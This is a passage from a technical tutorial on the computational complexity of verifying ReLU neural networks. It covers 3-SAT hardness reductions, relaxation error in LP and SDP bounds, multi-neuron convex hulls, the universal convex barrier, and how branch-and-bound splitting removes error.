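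The network has a single hidden layer, with one unstable neuron per clause and one per variable. The linear terms in xᵢ use neurons that are always active, because the inputs are never negative. Building the network from the 3-SAT formula takes polynomial time, so a polynomial-time exact verifier would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

### What the LP and SDP return

The triangle LP returns m for every formula. The penalty neuron's preactivation, 2xᵢ − 1, has bounds of −1 and 1, so the upper line of its triangle is

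z ≤ ((2xᵢ − 1) + 1)/2 = xᵢ.

The LP can set z to xᵢ, which makes the penalty zero everywhere, not just at 0 and 1. It can then set every input to ½ and every clause neuron's output to 0, so that each clause contributes 1. The LP value can't exceed m, because the triangles never allow a negative penalty or a contribution above 1.

The LP's relaxation error is therefore the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can leave false. This is 0 if the formula is satisfiable and at least 1 otherwise, so even deciding whether the LP has any error on a given network is NP-hard.

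The smallest case uses all eight possible clauses on three variables. Every assignment violates exactly one of them, so the true value is 7 and the LP value is 8. Removing any one clause makes the formula satisfiable, so both values become 7.

The basic SDP does no better. Give each variable its own unit vector pᵢ, perpendicular to e and to all the others, and set Xᵢ = (e + pᵢ)/2. Each Xᵢ satisfies the box constraints and has projection ½ onto e. The penalty neuron's preactivation vector is 2Xᵢ − e = pᵢ, which has length 1 and projection 0 onto e. By the formula for the sphere, the neuron can output (0 + 1)/2 = ½, which cancels the penalty. The clause neurons can again output 0, so the SDP value is also m for every formula.

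Adding constraints to the SDP can lower its value on some formulas, but no SDP relaxation of polynomial size achieves an approximation ratio better than 7/8 for MAX 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. *Lower bounds on the size of semidefinite programming relaxations* (2014) proves this without assuming P ≠ NP.

To apply this to networks, we can build one hidden layer with a neuron for every possible clause on n variables, about 4n³/3 of them, and use the output coefficients to select the clauses of a particular formula. The relaxation of the hidden layer is then the same for every formula on n variables, which is the setting the theorem covers.

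The trivial bound m achieves a ratio of 7/8. A random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so some assignment satisfies at least 7m/8 of the m clauses. On these networks, no polynomial-size LP or SDP has a better worst-case ratio than this trivial bound.

### The original proof and its repair

Katz and colleagues gave the first proof of this kind in an appendix to *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an exact verifier of that name. The clause terms above are theirs. To keep each input close to 0 or 1, they had the network compute

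ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

for a very small ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. They claimed that this holds only when x is within ε of 0 or 1.

In fact it holds for every x between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange set out to repair the proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) and explain the error in the expanded version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). In the middle of the range both ReLUs are off and the sum is 0, which the requirement allows. Setting every input to ½, which also defeats the triangle LP, therefore passes all the tests for every formula, satisfiable or not, so the original proof fails.

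Sälzer and Lange replace the faulty expression with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1. The penalty above is the negative of this function and uses one fewer unstable neuron. Sälzer and Lange note that Katz and colleagues also repaired this part of the proof in a later version.

The argument that the problem belongs to NP had a gap too. Katz and colleagues proposed an unsafe input as the short proof of a "yes", but they did not show that whenever an unsafe input exists, there is one with a short description. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off as the proof. Once the list is fixed, finding an unsafe input is a linear program, and a linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution has one with a short description.

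They also proved hardness for much simpler networks than the original proof used. One hidden layer and one output are enough, as in the construction above. In a separate result for networks with more layers, the problem remains hard even when all the weights and constants come from a set of three values, such as −1, 0 and 1.

### No bounded ratio to the true value

On the 3-SAT networks, the LP value is at most 8/7 of the true value. A relaxation with a constant-factor guarantee on every network might still be useful, even if the factor were 1,000, but Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the maximum to within any constant factor unless P = NP.

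Their proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph's nodes can be divided into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. Each edge's weight is a whole number and may be negative. Froese and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete.

The corresponding network has one input per node, and an edge of weight w between nodes i and j contributes

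w(ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ)) = w|xᵢ − xⱼ|.

Let the inputs lie between 0 and 1. If one group's inputs are all 0 and the other's are all 1, the output is the total weight between the groups. Fractional inputs can't produce an output above the largest such total. Choose a threshold uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and group the nodes by whether their inputs exceed it. The threshold separates nodes i and j with probability |xᵢ − xⱼ|, so the network's output is the average, over all thresholds, of the total weight between the groups, and an average can't exceed the maximum. The true value is therefore the largest total that any division achieves, which is never negative because putting all the nodes in one group gives 0.

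Suppose a relaxation always returned at most C times the true value. It would return 0 whenever the true value was 0 and a positive number otherwise, so we could use it to answer the question about the graph. This argument works for any C, even one that grows with the network.

The failure already occurs on a graph with three nodes and edge weights 1, −1 and −1. Separating one node from the other two cuts edges with a total weight of 0, 0 or −2, depending on the node, so the true value is 0. The LP sets all three inputs equal, so the negative edges contribute 0, but the triangle relaxation lets each of the positive edge's two neurons output ½. The LP value is therefore 1, which is larger than any multiple of the true value. The basic SDP also returns 1.

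An additive guarantee fails as well. The error scales with the output coefficients, so a fixed limit on it is only meaningful relative to the size of the network's output, which is about m on the 3-SAT networks. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* uses a theorem of Håstad's, which implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. A relaxation whose error was always below m/10 would distinguish them, because it would return at least m for the satisfiable formulas and less than m for the others. So unless P = NP, every polynomial-time relaxation has an error of at least m/10 on some of these networks.

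Spending longer designing a relaxation for each network would not remove the problem. Suppose every safe network had a polynomial-size relaxation that proved it safe, and a computer could quickly check both the relaxation and the bound. Then every safe network would have a short proof of safety, however long the relaxation took to find. That would imply NP = coNP, where coNP is the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short proof. Complexity theorists widely doubt this. The same limit applies to the convex hull of the whole network, which gives the exact value.

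Froese and colleagues prove hardness for almost any kind of input set, including every family of sets that contain a small ball around the origin, so the difficulty does not depend on the corners of a box.

### Networks with few inputs or few layers

In the 3-SAT networks, the number of inputs grows with the formula. If the numbers of inputs and layers are both small, an exact method can be efficient. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, describe one that lists every region of the input space on which the network is affine:

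1. The n neurons of the first hidden layer cut a d-dimensional input space into at most about nᵈ regions.
2. Within each region, the second layer's preactivations are affine, so its neurons cut the region into at most about nᵈ smaller ones.
3. This continues through all the hidden layers. With ℓ layers, counting the output layer, the final number of regions is at most about n to the power (ℓ − 1)d.
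4. An LP finds the maximum over each region, and the largest of these maxima is the true value.

For two inputs and two hidden layers of 50 neurons, this bound is 50⁴, or about 6 million regions. With five inputs, it is about 10¹⁷.

Froese and colleagues show that having few inputs doesn't make the problem easy. They start from a version of the mutual-friends problem in which people belong to k groups, and the task is to choose one person from each group so that all k are friends with one another. The network needs only k inputs because each input's value identifies the person chosen from one group.

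Each person gets a different whole number. For every person, three neurons create a narrow spike of height 1 where the input for that person's group equals their number. For every pair of friends from different groups, three more neurons create a spike where the two groups' inputs add up to the sum of the friends' numbers. No two pairs of people can have the same sum, because the spike would then fit both pairs. With 1 and 2 in one group and 3 and 4 in another, for example, the sum 5 could mean either 1 and 4 or 2 and 3. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 and 21 avoid this.

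If k mutual friends exist, all the spikes line up at their numbers, and the maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2, where the second term is the number of pairs. Otherwise, at every input, at least one group or pair contributes 0, so the maximum is lower by at least 1. For three groups, the maximum is 6 in the first case and at most 5 in the second.

This reduction shows that verification with one hidden layer is "W[1]-hard" in the number of inputs, d. An algorithm with a running time such as 2ᵈ times a fixed power of the network's size would give similarly fast algorithms for the friends problem and every other problem in the class W[1]. Researchers believe no such algorithms exist. Froese and colleagues prove stronger forms of hardness for networks with more layers. They also extend the result on approximation to any multiplicative factor, including for networks with few inputs.

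Froese and colleagues get a sharper result by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Under this hypothesis, for a fixed number of layers, the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to d, so listing all the regions is essentially optimal. W[1]-hardness makes fast algorithms unlikely under a weaker assumption, which could be true even if the hypothesis is false.

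Depth alone can also make the problem hard. Froese and colleagues prove that verification is NP-hard for networks with a single input if the number of layers is unlimited. The early layers of their network extract the digits of a long input number one at a time. Each digit encodes a separate choice, as a separate input would in a shallow network.

| Restriction on the network | Exact verification |
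|---|---|
| Fixed number of ReLUs | polynomial time |
| Fixed numbers of inputs and layers | polynomial time, but the exponent grows with both |
| One hidden layer, any number of inputs | NP-hard |
| One input, any number of layers | NP-hard |

### How much this says about trained networks

NP-hardness describes how the worst-case running time grows over an infinite family of networks. It doesn't imply that any particular network is hard to verify, or that trained networks usually are. The 3-SAT networks have weights chosen by hand to represent a logic formula, and there is no obvious reason for training to produce similar weights. These theorems are therefore compatible with α,β-CROWN's success on 94% of the queries in the 2026 competition.

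*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* shows that networks can be hard to verify even without exact coincidences between their weights. Such coincidences would be very unlikely in a trained network, but their absence alone can't explain this success. The paper builds a slightly different 3-SAT network, with weights no larger than 1, and adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to every weight and constant.

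In a large formula, so many small changes could hide a difference of one clause. The paper therefore uses Håstad's formulas, which are either satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their clauses violated by every assignment. This puts the true value at least m/60, or about 0.017m, above or below the safety limit, while the noise moves the output by no more than about 0.009m on average. The probability that the noise changes the correct verdict is at most e^(−m/8). An exact verifier that was fast on average over the noise for every original network would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for 3-SAT. The paper does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

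It is difficult to predict how well a verifier will do on a network, even from the way the network was trained. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, compared networks that differed only in the random seed used in training. The standard deviation of their certified robustness was larger than the improvements that recent papers report for new methods. Some of this variation may come from real differences in robustness rather than relaxation error, but we can't predict either from a worst-case theorem.

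Designers can also avoid the hard problem by accepting an inexact answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks built to be certifiable, distinguishes verification from certification, which only has to return some radius within which the classification cannot change. These networks provide such a radius without an external verifier, but it may be much smaller than the largest safe one. Finding the largest to a chosen precision would mean running a complete verifier repeatedly, halving the range of possible radii each time, and each run would solve an instance of the NP-hard problem.

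## Can a tighter relaxation of neurons or layers remove the error?

NP-hardness limits what an efficient relaxation can do in the worst case, but a better relaxation can still help a great deal on particular networks. The triangle is the smallest convex set containing the graph of one ReLU, so a tighter LP has to relax a larger part of the network as a unit. The table lists the options in order of size.

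| What the relaxation encloses exactly | Value on the two-neuron example | Exact on every network? | Usable in polynomial time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ReLU, as a function of its preactivation | 3 | no | yes |
| One neuron, as a function of all its inputs | 2 | no | yes |
| A group of k neurons, as functions of all their inputs | 2 | no | yes, for fixed k |
| A whole layer | 2 | only with one hidden layer | not unless P = NP |
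| The whole network | 2 | yes | not unless P = NP |

### The barrier for single ReLUs

The convex relaxation barrier of Salman and colleagues concerns the first row. No choice of slopes lets bound propagation give a tighter bound than the triangle LP whose preactivation bounds all come from earlier LPs.

The barrier also covers a method that looks as if it should escape. Instead of relaxing the ReLUs, we can keep them exact and relax the equations that connect them to the inputs. In the two-neuron example, drop the equations v₁ = x₁ + x₂ and v₂ = x₁ − x₂, and add a penalty to the objective that is zero whenever they hold:

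z₁ + z₂ + ½(x₁ + x₂ − v₁) + ½(x₁ − x₂ − v₂).

The maximum of this expression is still a valid upper bound, and it is easy to compute because the terms in x and the term for each neuron can be maximised separately. The terms in x add up to x₁, which is at most 1. Each neuron contributes ReLU(v) − v/2, which is at most 1 for v between −2 and 2. The resulting bound is 3, the same as the LP value, and no other choice of the two multipliers gives a smaller one.

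Salman and colleagues prove that once the problem is split into a separate problem for each neuron, keeping the ReLU exact never gives a better bound than using its convex hull. Each neuron's problem has a linear objective over the graph of its ReLU, and a linear objective has the same maximum over a set as over the set's convex hull. This limit does not apply to the SDP relaxation, because its matrix also relates different neurons to each other.

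### One neuron with all its inputs

The triangle relaxation bounds a neuron's output using only its preactivation. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson et al., 2020) instead describes the smallest convex set that contains every possible combination of the neuron's inputs and output when the inputs range over a box.

To see what this set looks like, rescale each input to a number tᵢ between 0 and 1, where 0 is the end of the range that makes the preactivation smallest and 1 is the end that makes it largest. Let aᵢ be the amount by which the preactivation rises as tᵢ goes from 0 to 1. The preactivation is then l + a₁t₁ + … + aₙtₙ, and its upper bound u is l + a₁ + … + aₙ. Now consider inequalities of the form

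z ≤ c₁t₁ + … + cₙtₙ, where each cᵢ is between 0 and aᵢ and the cᵢ add up to u.

All of these bounds are valid. The ReLU is convex and the right-hand side is linear, so it is enough to check the corners of the box. At a corner, the right-hand side is u minus the cᵢ of the inputs that are at 0. The preactivation is u minus the aᵢ of the same inputs, so it is no larger than the right-hand side. Since the right-hand side is never negative, it is at least the ReLU's output.

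The triangle's upper line is the member of this family that divides u among the inputs in proportion to aᵢ. The tightest members instead concentrate u on a few inputs, so that some get their full aᵢ, one more gets whatever is left, and the rest get nothing. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that these inequalities, together with z ≥ 0, z ≥ v and the limits of the box, describe the convex hull exactly.

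There can be a huge number of them. With d inputs, the maximum is ⌈d/2⌉ times the number of ways to choose ⌈d/2⌉ inputs out of d. This is 2 for two inputs, 1,260 for ten, and about 10²³⁷ for 784.

An LP solver doesn't need the whole list, though, only a way to find an inequality that a candidate solution violates, if there is one. The smallest right-hand side comes from giving as much of u as possible to the input with the smallest tᵢ, then to the next smallest, until u runs out. If z is no larger than this minimum, the candidate satisfies every inequality in the family. Otherwise, the inequality with the smallest right-hand side is the one it violates most. Sorting the inputs takes about n log n steps, and Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also give a version that takes time proportional to n.

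### The two-neuron example again

For both neurons in the example, a₁, a₂ and u are all 2, so a single input can take all of u. The inequalities are

z₁ ≤ 1 + min(x₁, x₂) and z₂ ≤ 1 + min(x₁, −x₂).

The triangle LP's solution was the input (1, 0) with z₁ = z₂ = 1.5. At that point, the search finds z₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ for the first neuron and z₂ ≤ 1 − x₂ for the second. Adding them gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2. Since 2 is the true maximum, one round of new inequalities removes the entire error.

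Neither inequality includes the other neuron, but x₂ connects them because raising it loosens the limit on z₁ and tightens the limit on z₂. The triangle inequalities also contained x₂, but with half the weight.

### How much this helps, and where it doesn't

The ellipsoid method can solve an LP with exponentially many inequalities in polynomial time if there is a fast way to find violated ones. In practice, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues use a simpler procedure, OptC2V, which solves the triangle LP, adds the most violated inequality for each neuron, and solves again, for three rounds. A faster version, FastC2V, is a form of bound propagation that replaces a neuron's upper line with one inequality from the new family.

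The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method verified, excluding those the network misclassified. The last column counts images on which an attack found no adversarial example.

| Network | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle LP | OptC2V | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 6×100 | 160 | 279 | 201 | 429 | 842 |
| MNIST, fully connected, 9×200 | 259 | 392 | 307 | 528 | 911 |
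| MNIST, large convolutional | 652 | 691 | 743 | 771 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 359 | 390 | 373 | 398 | 482 |

FastC2V beat the triangle LP on six of the seven networks tested and took much less time. On the 6×100 network, it averaged 9 seconds per image, compared with 50 for the triangle LP and 137 for OptC2V. So using a single well-chosen upper inequality usually gave better results than solving the triangle LP exactly. A wide gap to the attack limit remains on the fully connected networks, although some of it may be due to the attack.

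How much the new inequalities tighten the bound depends on where in the box the LP's solution lies. Take a neuron that adds up n inputs between −1 and 1, with n even. If half of the inputs are 1 and the other half are −1, the preactivation is 0. The triangle allows an output of n/2 there, while the multi-input hull allows only 0. But at the centre of the box every tᵢ is ½, so every way of dividing up u gives the limit u/2, and the hull is no tighter than the triangle. For the layer with m neurons, d inputs and random ±1 weights, the LP value is therefore at least md/2 even with the new inequalities, whereas the SDP value is far lower when m and d are large. On the two-neuron example, the multi-input hull is tighter than the SDP, giving 2 rather than 2.41.

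De Palma and colleagues point out that the hull can even be looser than the triangle in deeper layers if the verifier leaves out separately computed preactivation bounds. For example, the inputs z₁ and z₂ of the earlier neuron z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1.5) each lie between 0 and 2, but their sum is never more than 2. A hull built on the box alone includes the impossible corner (2, 2), and a direct calculation shows that it allows z₃ = 1.25. The triangle with the exact preactivation upper bound of 0.5 allows at most z₃ = 0.5. They therefore keep both sets of inequalities.

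Multi-input hulls leave the LP value at m for every formula on the 3-SAT networks of the previous section. The penalty neurons have one input each, so their hull is the triangle. The clause neurons count against the objective, so the LP minimises their outputs, while the new inequalities only bound those outputs from above. Some such failure was expected, because the LP is solvable in polynomial time.

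### Groups of neurons

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives a network for which no relaxation that handles neurons one at a time is exact. The network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) with two separate neurons, for x between −1 and 1. As in the earlier example with duplicate neurons, the true value is 0 but the triangle LP gives ½. Multi-input hulls also give ½, because each neuron has only one input. A relaxation that encloses both neurons together includes the equation z₁ = z₂ and gives 0.

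An LP can enclose k neurons together because they have at most 2ᵏ on/off patterns. For each pattern, the inputs and outputs form a convex set described by a few linear inequalities. The convex hull consists of all weighted averages of points from these sets, and an LP can represent it with one copy of the variables per pattern. This is manageable for three neurons (8 copies) but not for thirty (about a billion).

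The hull is simpler if neurons share inputs only through one weighted sum t. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* shows that the hull for one such neuron, with t included as a variable, consists of the weighted averages of points in two triangles, one for each end of t's range. It uses the same two ends to describe the hull for a pair of such neurons. For example, let t be u₁ for the neuron with preactivation ½u₁ + u₂ from the first section. When the preactivation is 0, the neuron's ordinary triangle allows outputs up to 0.75. If u₁ = 1, the preactivation ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, and the triangle for that range allows outputs only up to 0.375 at the same preactivation.

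Relaxing larger groups of neurons together doesn't always tighten the bound. On the unit square, the larger of x₁ and x₂ equals x₂ + z, where z = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its true maximum is 1. The triangle LP gives an upper bound of 1.5. The early multi-neuron method k-ReLU gives the same bound for any k, because it groups only unstable neurons and this network has just one. The multi-input hull constrains z using x₁ and x₂ individually as well as their difference. It includes the inequality z ≤ 1 − x₂, which brings the bound down to exactly 1.

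Since joint bounds take a lot of computation, Shmuel and Katz compute them only for a small set of neurons. They choose the set with branch-and-bound rules designed to identify the neurons whose relaxation adds the most error. With this addition, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more queries on MNIST networks, in 17% less time.

For any fixed k, the convex hulls of all groups of k neurons in a layer still form an LP of polynomial size, so the 7/8 limit from the previous section applies to it whether or not P = NP.

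### Whole layers and the universal barrier

The tightest relaxation that handles one layer at a time uses the convex hull of each entire layer. This relaxation is exact for a network with one hidden layer, because the objective is linear in that layer's outputs. The 3-SAT networks have only one hidden layer, so optimising over the hull of a layer is NP-hard.

Mao and colleagues prove that layer hulls still fail on deeper networks, even with unlimited computing time. For any input polytope with more than one point, and any number T, there is a ReLU network on which the relaxation error is at least T. They call this the *universal convex barrier* and have checked all their proofs in the proof assistant Lean.

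Their smallest example has one input x between −1 and 1. The first layer computes

y₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and y₂ = ReLU(x).

As x increases from −1 to 1, the point (y₁, y₂) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then turns and moves to (2, 1). The convex hull of this bent path contains the midpoint of its two ends, (1, ½), which the network never reaches. The rest of the network computes

−|y₁ − 1| − |y₂ − ½|,

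using two ReLUs for each absolute value. This is 0 at (1, ½) but at most −½ anywhere on the path. The true value is therefore −½ and the relaxation's value is 0. Multiplying the output by 2T turns the error of ½ into an error of T.

No improvement to the first layer's relaxation can prevent this, because the hull contains only averages of points that the network produces. A linear function of y₁ and y₂ can't be larger at an average than at every point averaged. The second layer isn't linear, so its output can be larger when the average is used as if it were an actual pair of outputs.

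A relaxation that encloses both layers at once would be exact here. Mao and colleagues restore the error by separating the two halves with layers that pass y₁ and y₂ along unchanged. With enough of these layers, no block of consecutive layers that the relaxation handles together includes parts of both halves. Suppose the relaxation handles 90% of the network's depth at a time. The example has 5 layers, counting linear steps and ReLUs separately. Adding 55 pass-through layers makes 60, and the relaxation can then enclose any 54 consecutive layers exactly and still have the same error. The same construction works for every fraction below 100%.

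A real verifier could delete the idle layers, so this isn't a realistic obstacle in itself. The result is about what local hulls can guarantee, and it complements NP-hardness. NP-hardness applies to every efficient method but depends on P ≠ NP. The universal barrier holds without that assumption and even with unlimited computation, but only for relaxations that enclose the network piece by piece.

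### The hull of the whole network

Relaxing the whole network at once to the convex hull of its graph removes the error. The objective c·f(x) is linear in (x, f(x)), so its maximum over the hull equals its maximum over the graph, which is the true value.

This makes using the hull as hard as exact verification, as Tjandraatmadja and colleagues note. The hull of a single neuron can also need exponentially many inequalities, but it remains usable because there is a fast way to find a violated one. If a polynomial-time method could do this for whole networks, the ellipsoid method would turn it into a polynomial-time exact verifier, so no such method exists unless P = NP.

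### Two ways past the barrier

Mao and colleagues show that layer hulls can become exact if we change the problem we give them. One way is to rewrite the network. Let m and n be the true minimum and maximum of the output y, and add a final step that computes

m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n).

This doesn't change any real output. But the difference between the two ReLUs is always between 0 and n − m, and the layer hull includes this constraint, so the relaxed output now stays between m and n.

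If we want only an upper bound, the triangle and one extra ReLU are enough. In the two-neuron example, replace the output z₁ + z₂ with

z₁ + z₂ − ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 2).

The triangle requires the new ReLU's output to be at least z₁ + z₂ − 2, so the LP value falls from 3 to 2. But we had to know the answer, 2, to write the formula. Subtracting ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1.9) instead would change what the network computes, and checking that such a rewrite leaves the network's output unchanged is the original verification problem.

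Mao and colleagues argue that rewriting a network can't make single-neuron relaxations exact in the same way. They cite a theorem by Baader and colleagues, which they say rules out exact triangle bounds for any network that computes the larger of two numbers. This can't be right for a single fixed box. On the unit square, the triangle LP bounds y = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) between 0 and 1.5. Subtracting ReLU(y − 1) clips y at 1, which doesn't change the function on the square, and the LP then gives the exact bounds of 0 and 1. The theorem can hold only if it also requires exact bounds on smaller boxes, and clipping doesn't guarantee those for layer hulls either.

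The other way is to divide the input set. In the smallest example, cutting the input set at x = 0 splits the bent path into two straight segments. Each is convex, so the first layer's hull adds no false points and the error disappears. More generally, Mao and colleagues prove that layer hulls are exact on any part of the input set whose image after every layer is a convex polytope.

Tighter relaxations can reduce the number of parts needed. For a network that finds the largest of d numbers by comparing them one after another, Mao and colleagues count 2ᵈ⁻¹ parts (524,288 for d = 20) for branch-and-bound with a single-neuron relaxation, but only one with layer hulls.

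## How does splitting the input remove the error?

Splitting applies the same relaxation to smaller input sets. The verifier divides the input set into parts, computes the relaxation's value on each, and takes the largest as the value of the whole partition.

### Why the largest value is still a valid bound

Anderson and colleagues prove two facts about this procedure for the LP, as Propositions 3 and 4. The first is that the partition's value is still an upper bound:

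1. Take an input x\* at which the network reaches the true value.
2. The parts cover the input set, so x\* lies in one of them.
3. The LP for that part allows x\* together with the network's real outputs, so its value is at least the true value.
4. The largest value over all the parts is therefore at least the true value too.

The second is that the partition's value never exceeds the unsplit LP value. On any part, a neuron's preactivation stays within its old bounds and may cover a shorter range. The triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph over that range, so a shorter range gives a triangle inside the old one. Every point the LP allows on the part was allowed before the split, so the maximum can't go up.

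The proof covers one hidden layer. The same argument works for deeper networks if the preactivation bounds on each part are no looser than the original ones. The verifier can ensure this by keeping the tighter of the old and new bounds.

The guarantee does not extend to bound propagation with slopes set by a fixed rule. Suppose we want to maximise −ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 0.9. DeepPoly's rule sets the slope to 0, which gives the true maximum, 0. If we cut the range in half at −0.05, the right-hand part runs from −0.05 to 0.9, so the rule changes the slope to 1 and the bound rises to 0.05. A verifier can avoid this by keeping the old bound whenever it is lower.

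### Fixing the sign of a neuron

Neither fact guarantees that a split will help. Splitting where a ReLU bends, at preactivation v = 0, is certain to remove error.

On the part where v is at least 0, the lower bound l becomes 0. The triangle's upper line is then z ≤ v, and the triangle collapses onto the ReLU, as it does for any stable neuron. The same happens on the part where v is negative, because the upper bound u becomes 0 and the output must be 0. (LPs can't use strict inequalities, so in practice both parts include v = 0. This is harmless because the two pieces of the ReLU agree there.)

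The verifier must also add the sign condition to the LP. For example, the maximum of x − 2ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1 is 0. With the ReLU on, the expression becomes −x, which is at most 0 when x ≥ 0 but reaches 1 if the LP still allows x = −1. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) extends bound propagation to include these sign conditions.

Proposition 5 of Anderson and colleagues applies this to a whole layer. For a network with one hidden layer of n neurons, the partition has one part for each pattern of signs, up to 2ⁿ in all. On each part, every triangle collapses, so each LP describes the network exactly and the partition's relaxation error is zero.

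For networks with few inputs, most of these parts are empty. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio, 2013) counts the rest by treating each neuron as the plane on which its preactivation is zero. With two inputs, the planes are lines. A new line crosses each of m existing lines at most once, so they cut it into at most m + 1 pieces, and each piece divides one region into two. One, two, three and four lines therefore make at most 2, 4, 7 and 11 regions. Three neurons have eight sign patterns, so at least one pattern never occurs.

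For d inputs, the maximum is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of n. Serra and colleagues, in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), credit this bound to Zaslavsky. For 100 neurons and two inputs, it gives 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 regions, compared with about 10³⁰ sign patterns. But if there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum is 2ⁿ and rules nothing out. An image with 784 pixels and a layer of 100 neurons falls into this case, although a small box around the image may still meet only a few of the regions.

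The verifier can split on one neuron at a time without listing the regions in advance, because the LP for an empty part has no solution. *Learning to Split* (2025) notes that a split can also fix whether other neurons are on or off, so they don't need to be split. For example, if two neurons have preactivations x and x − ½, both are off wherever x is negative, so three parts are enough.

### Two splits that only work together

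In the two-neuron example, the true value is 2 and the LP value is 3. Splitting gives:

| Split on | Partition's value | Input where the LP reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither neuron | 3 | any input with x₁ = 1 |
| First neuron | 3 | (1, 1) |
| Second neuron | 3 | (1, −1) |
| Both neurons | 2 | (1, 0), among others |

To check the second row, take the part where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. The first neuron's output is now exactly x₁ + x₂. The second neuron's preactivation still ranges from −2 to 2 on this part, so its upper line is unchanged, and

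z₁ + z₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2.

At (1, 1) the right-hand side is 2 + 1 = 3.

Before any split, the LP reached 3 along the whole edge x₁ = 1. At (1, 1), the first neuron's preactivation is at its upper bound, where the triangle has no slack, so all the error comes from the second neuron. The roles are swapped at (1, −1), where all the error comes from the first. Splitting on one neuron removes the error it causes, but the LP's solution can move to the end of the edge where the other neuron causes all the error.

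Neither split reduces the error on its own, but together they remove it entirely. A verifier that ranks neurons by how much a single split improves the bound would score both at zero. Choosing which neurons to split is harder because the benefit of one split can depend on which others are made.

Branch-and-bound needs only three final parts here instead of four. After it splits on the first neuron, the part where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 already has a value of 2, so the verifier only has to split the other part again.

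### Splits in deeper networks

With several layers, an LP can have a collapsed triangle and still be wrong about the values that enter it. Take the earlier network with z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1.5), whose true maximum is 0.5:

| Split on | Preactivation bounds for z₃ | Partition's value |
|---|---|---|
| No neuron | −1.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Third neuron only | −1.5 to 1.5 before the split | 1.5 |
| First and second neurons | −1.5 to 1.5, not updated | 1 |
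| First and second neurons | recomputed on each part | 0.5 |

Splitting on the third neuron doesn't reduce the error because the relaxed first layer still allows it a preactivation of 1.5. Splitting on the first two neurons makes that layer exact, so the third neuron's preactivation can't exceed 0.5. Its triangle relaxation still adds error if it uses the old bounds, but recomputing the bounds removes that error, so the third neuron doesn't need a split.

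For this reason, Bunel and colleagues recommend recomputing bounds after each split (*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, 2019). They add that updating every layer can take too much computation and that updating only some layers is sometimes enough. Even without updates, the error disappears once the verifier has split on every unstable neuron.

### Cutting along the inputs instead

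A verifier can also split the range of one input, say at its midpoint. Each part is a smaller box, which narrows the range of every neuron that uses that input. Bunel and colleagues point out two advantages: no part can be empty, and it is easy to recompute tighter bounds at every layer. Splitting on a neuron may not tighten the bounds of earlier layers as easily.

However, a coordinate cut usually doesn't line up with the neurons' bends. In the two-neuron example, cutting either input at 0 lowers the LP value from 3 to 2.67, a lower value than a single neuron split gives. But cutting both inputs at 0 gives four boxes and a value of 2.5, while splitting both neurons gives four parts and a value of 2. For a grid of N × N equal boxes, a direct calculation gives a value of 2 + 1/N. No finite grid of this kind removes the error, because the box at the corner (1, 1) always contains points on both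 sides of the line x₁ = x₂, where the second neuron bends.

For a network with one hidden layer, the error is at most a constant times the diameter of the largest box, so small enough boxes make it as small as we like. Finitely many boxes are therefore enough to prove a safety limit strictly above the true value, but in high dimensions there can be far too many. Halving the range of each of 784 pixels once gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) cites this growth as the reason many verifiers moved to ReLU splits, especially for images.

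Verifiers still split the input for problems with few inputs, such as controllers. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes an input-splitting mode of alpha-beta-CROWN. The mode's simplest rule is to split the longest edge of the input box. *Closing the Loop* (2026), on neural feedback systems, lists the same rule and notes that it ignores how the network depends on each input.

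### What a cut does to the SDP

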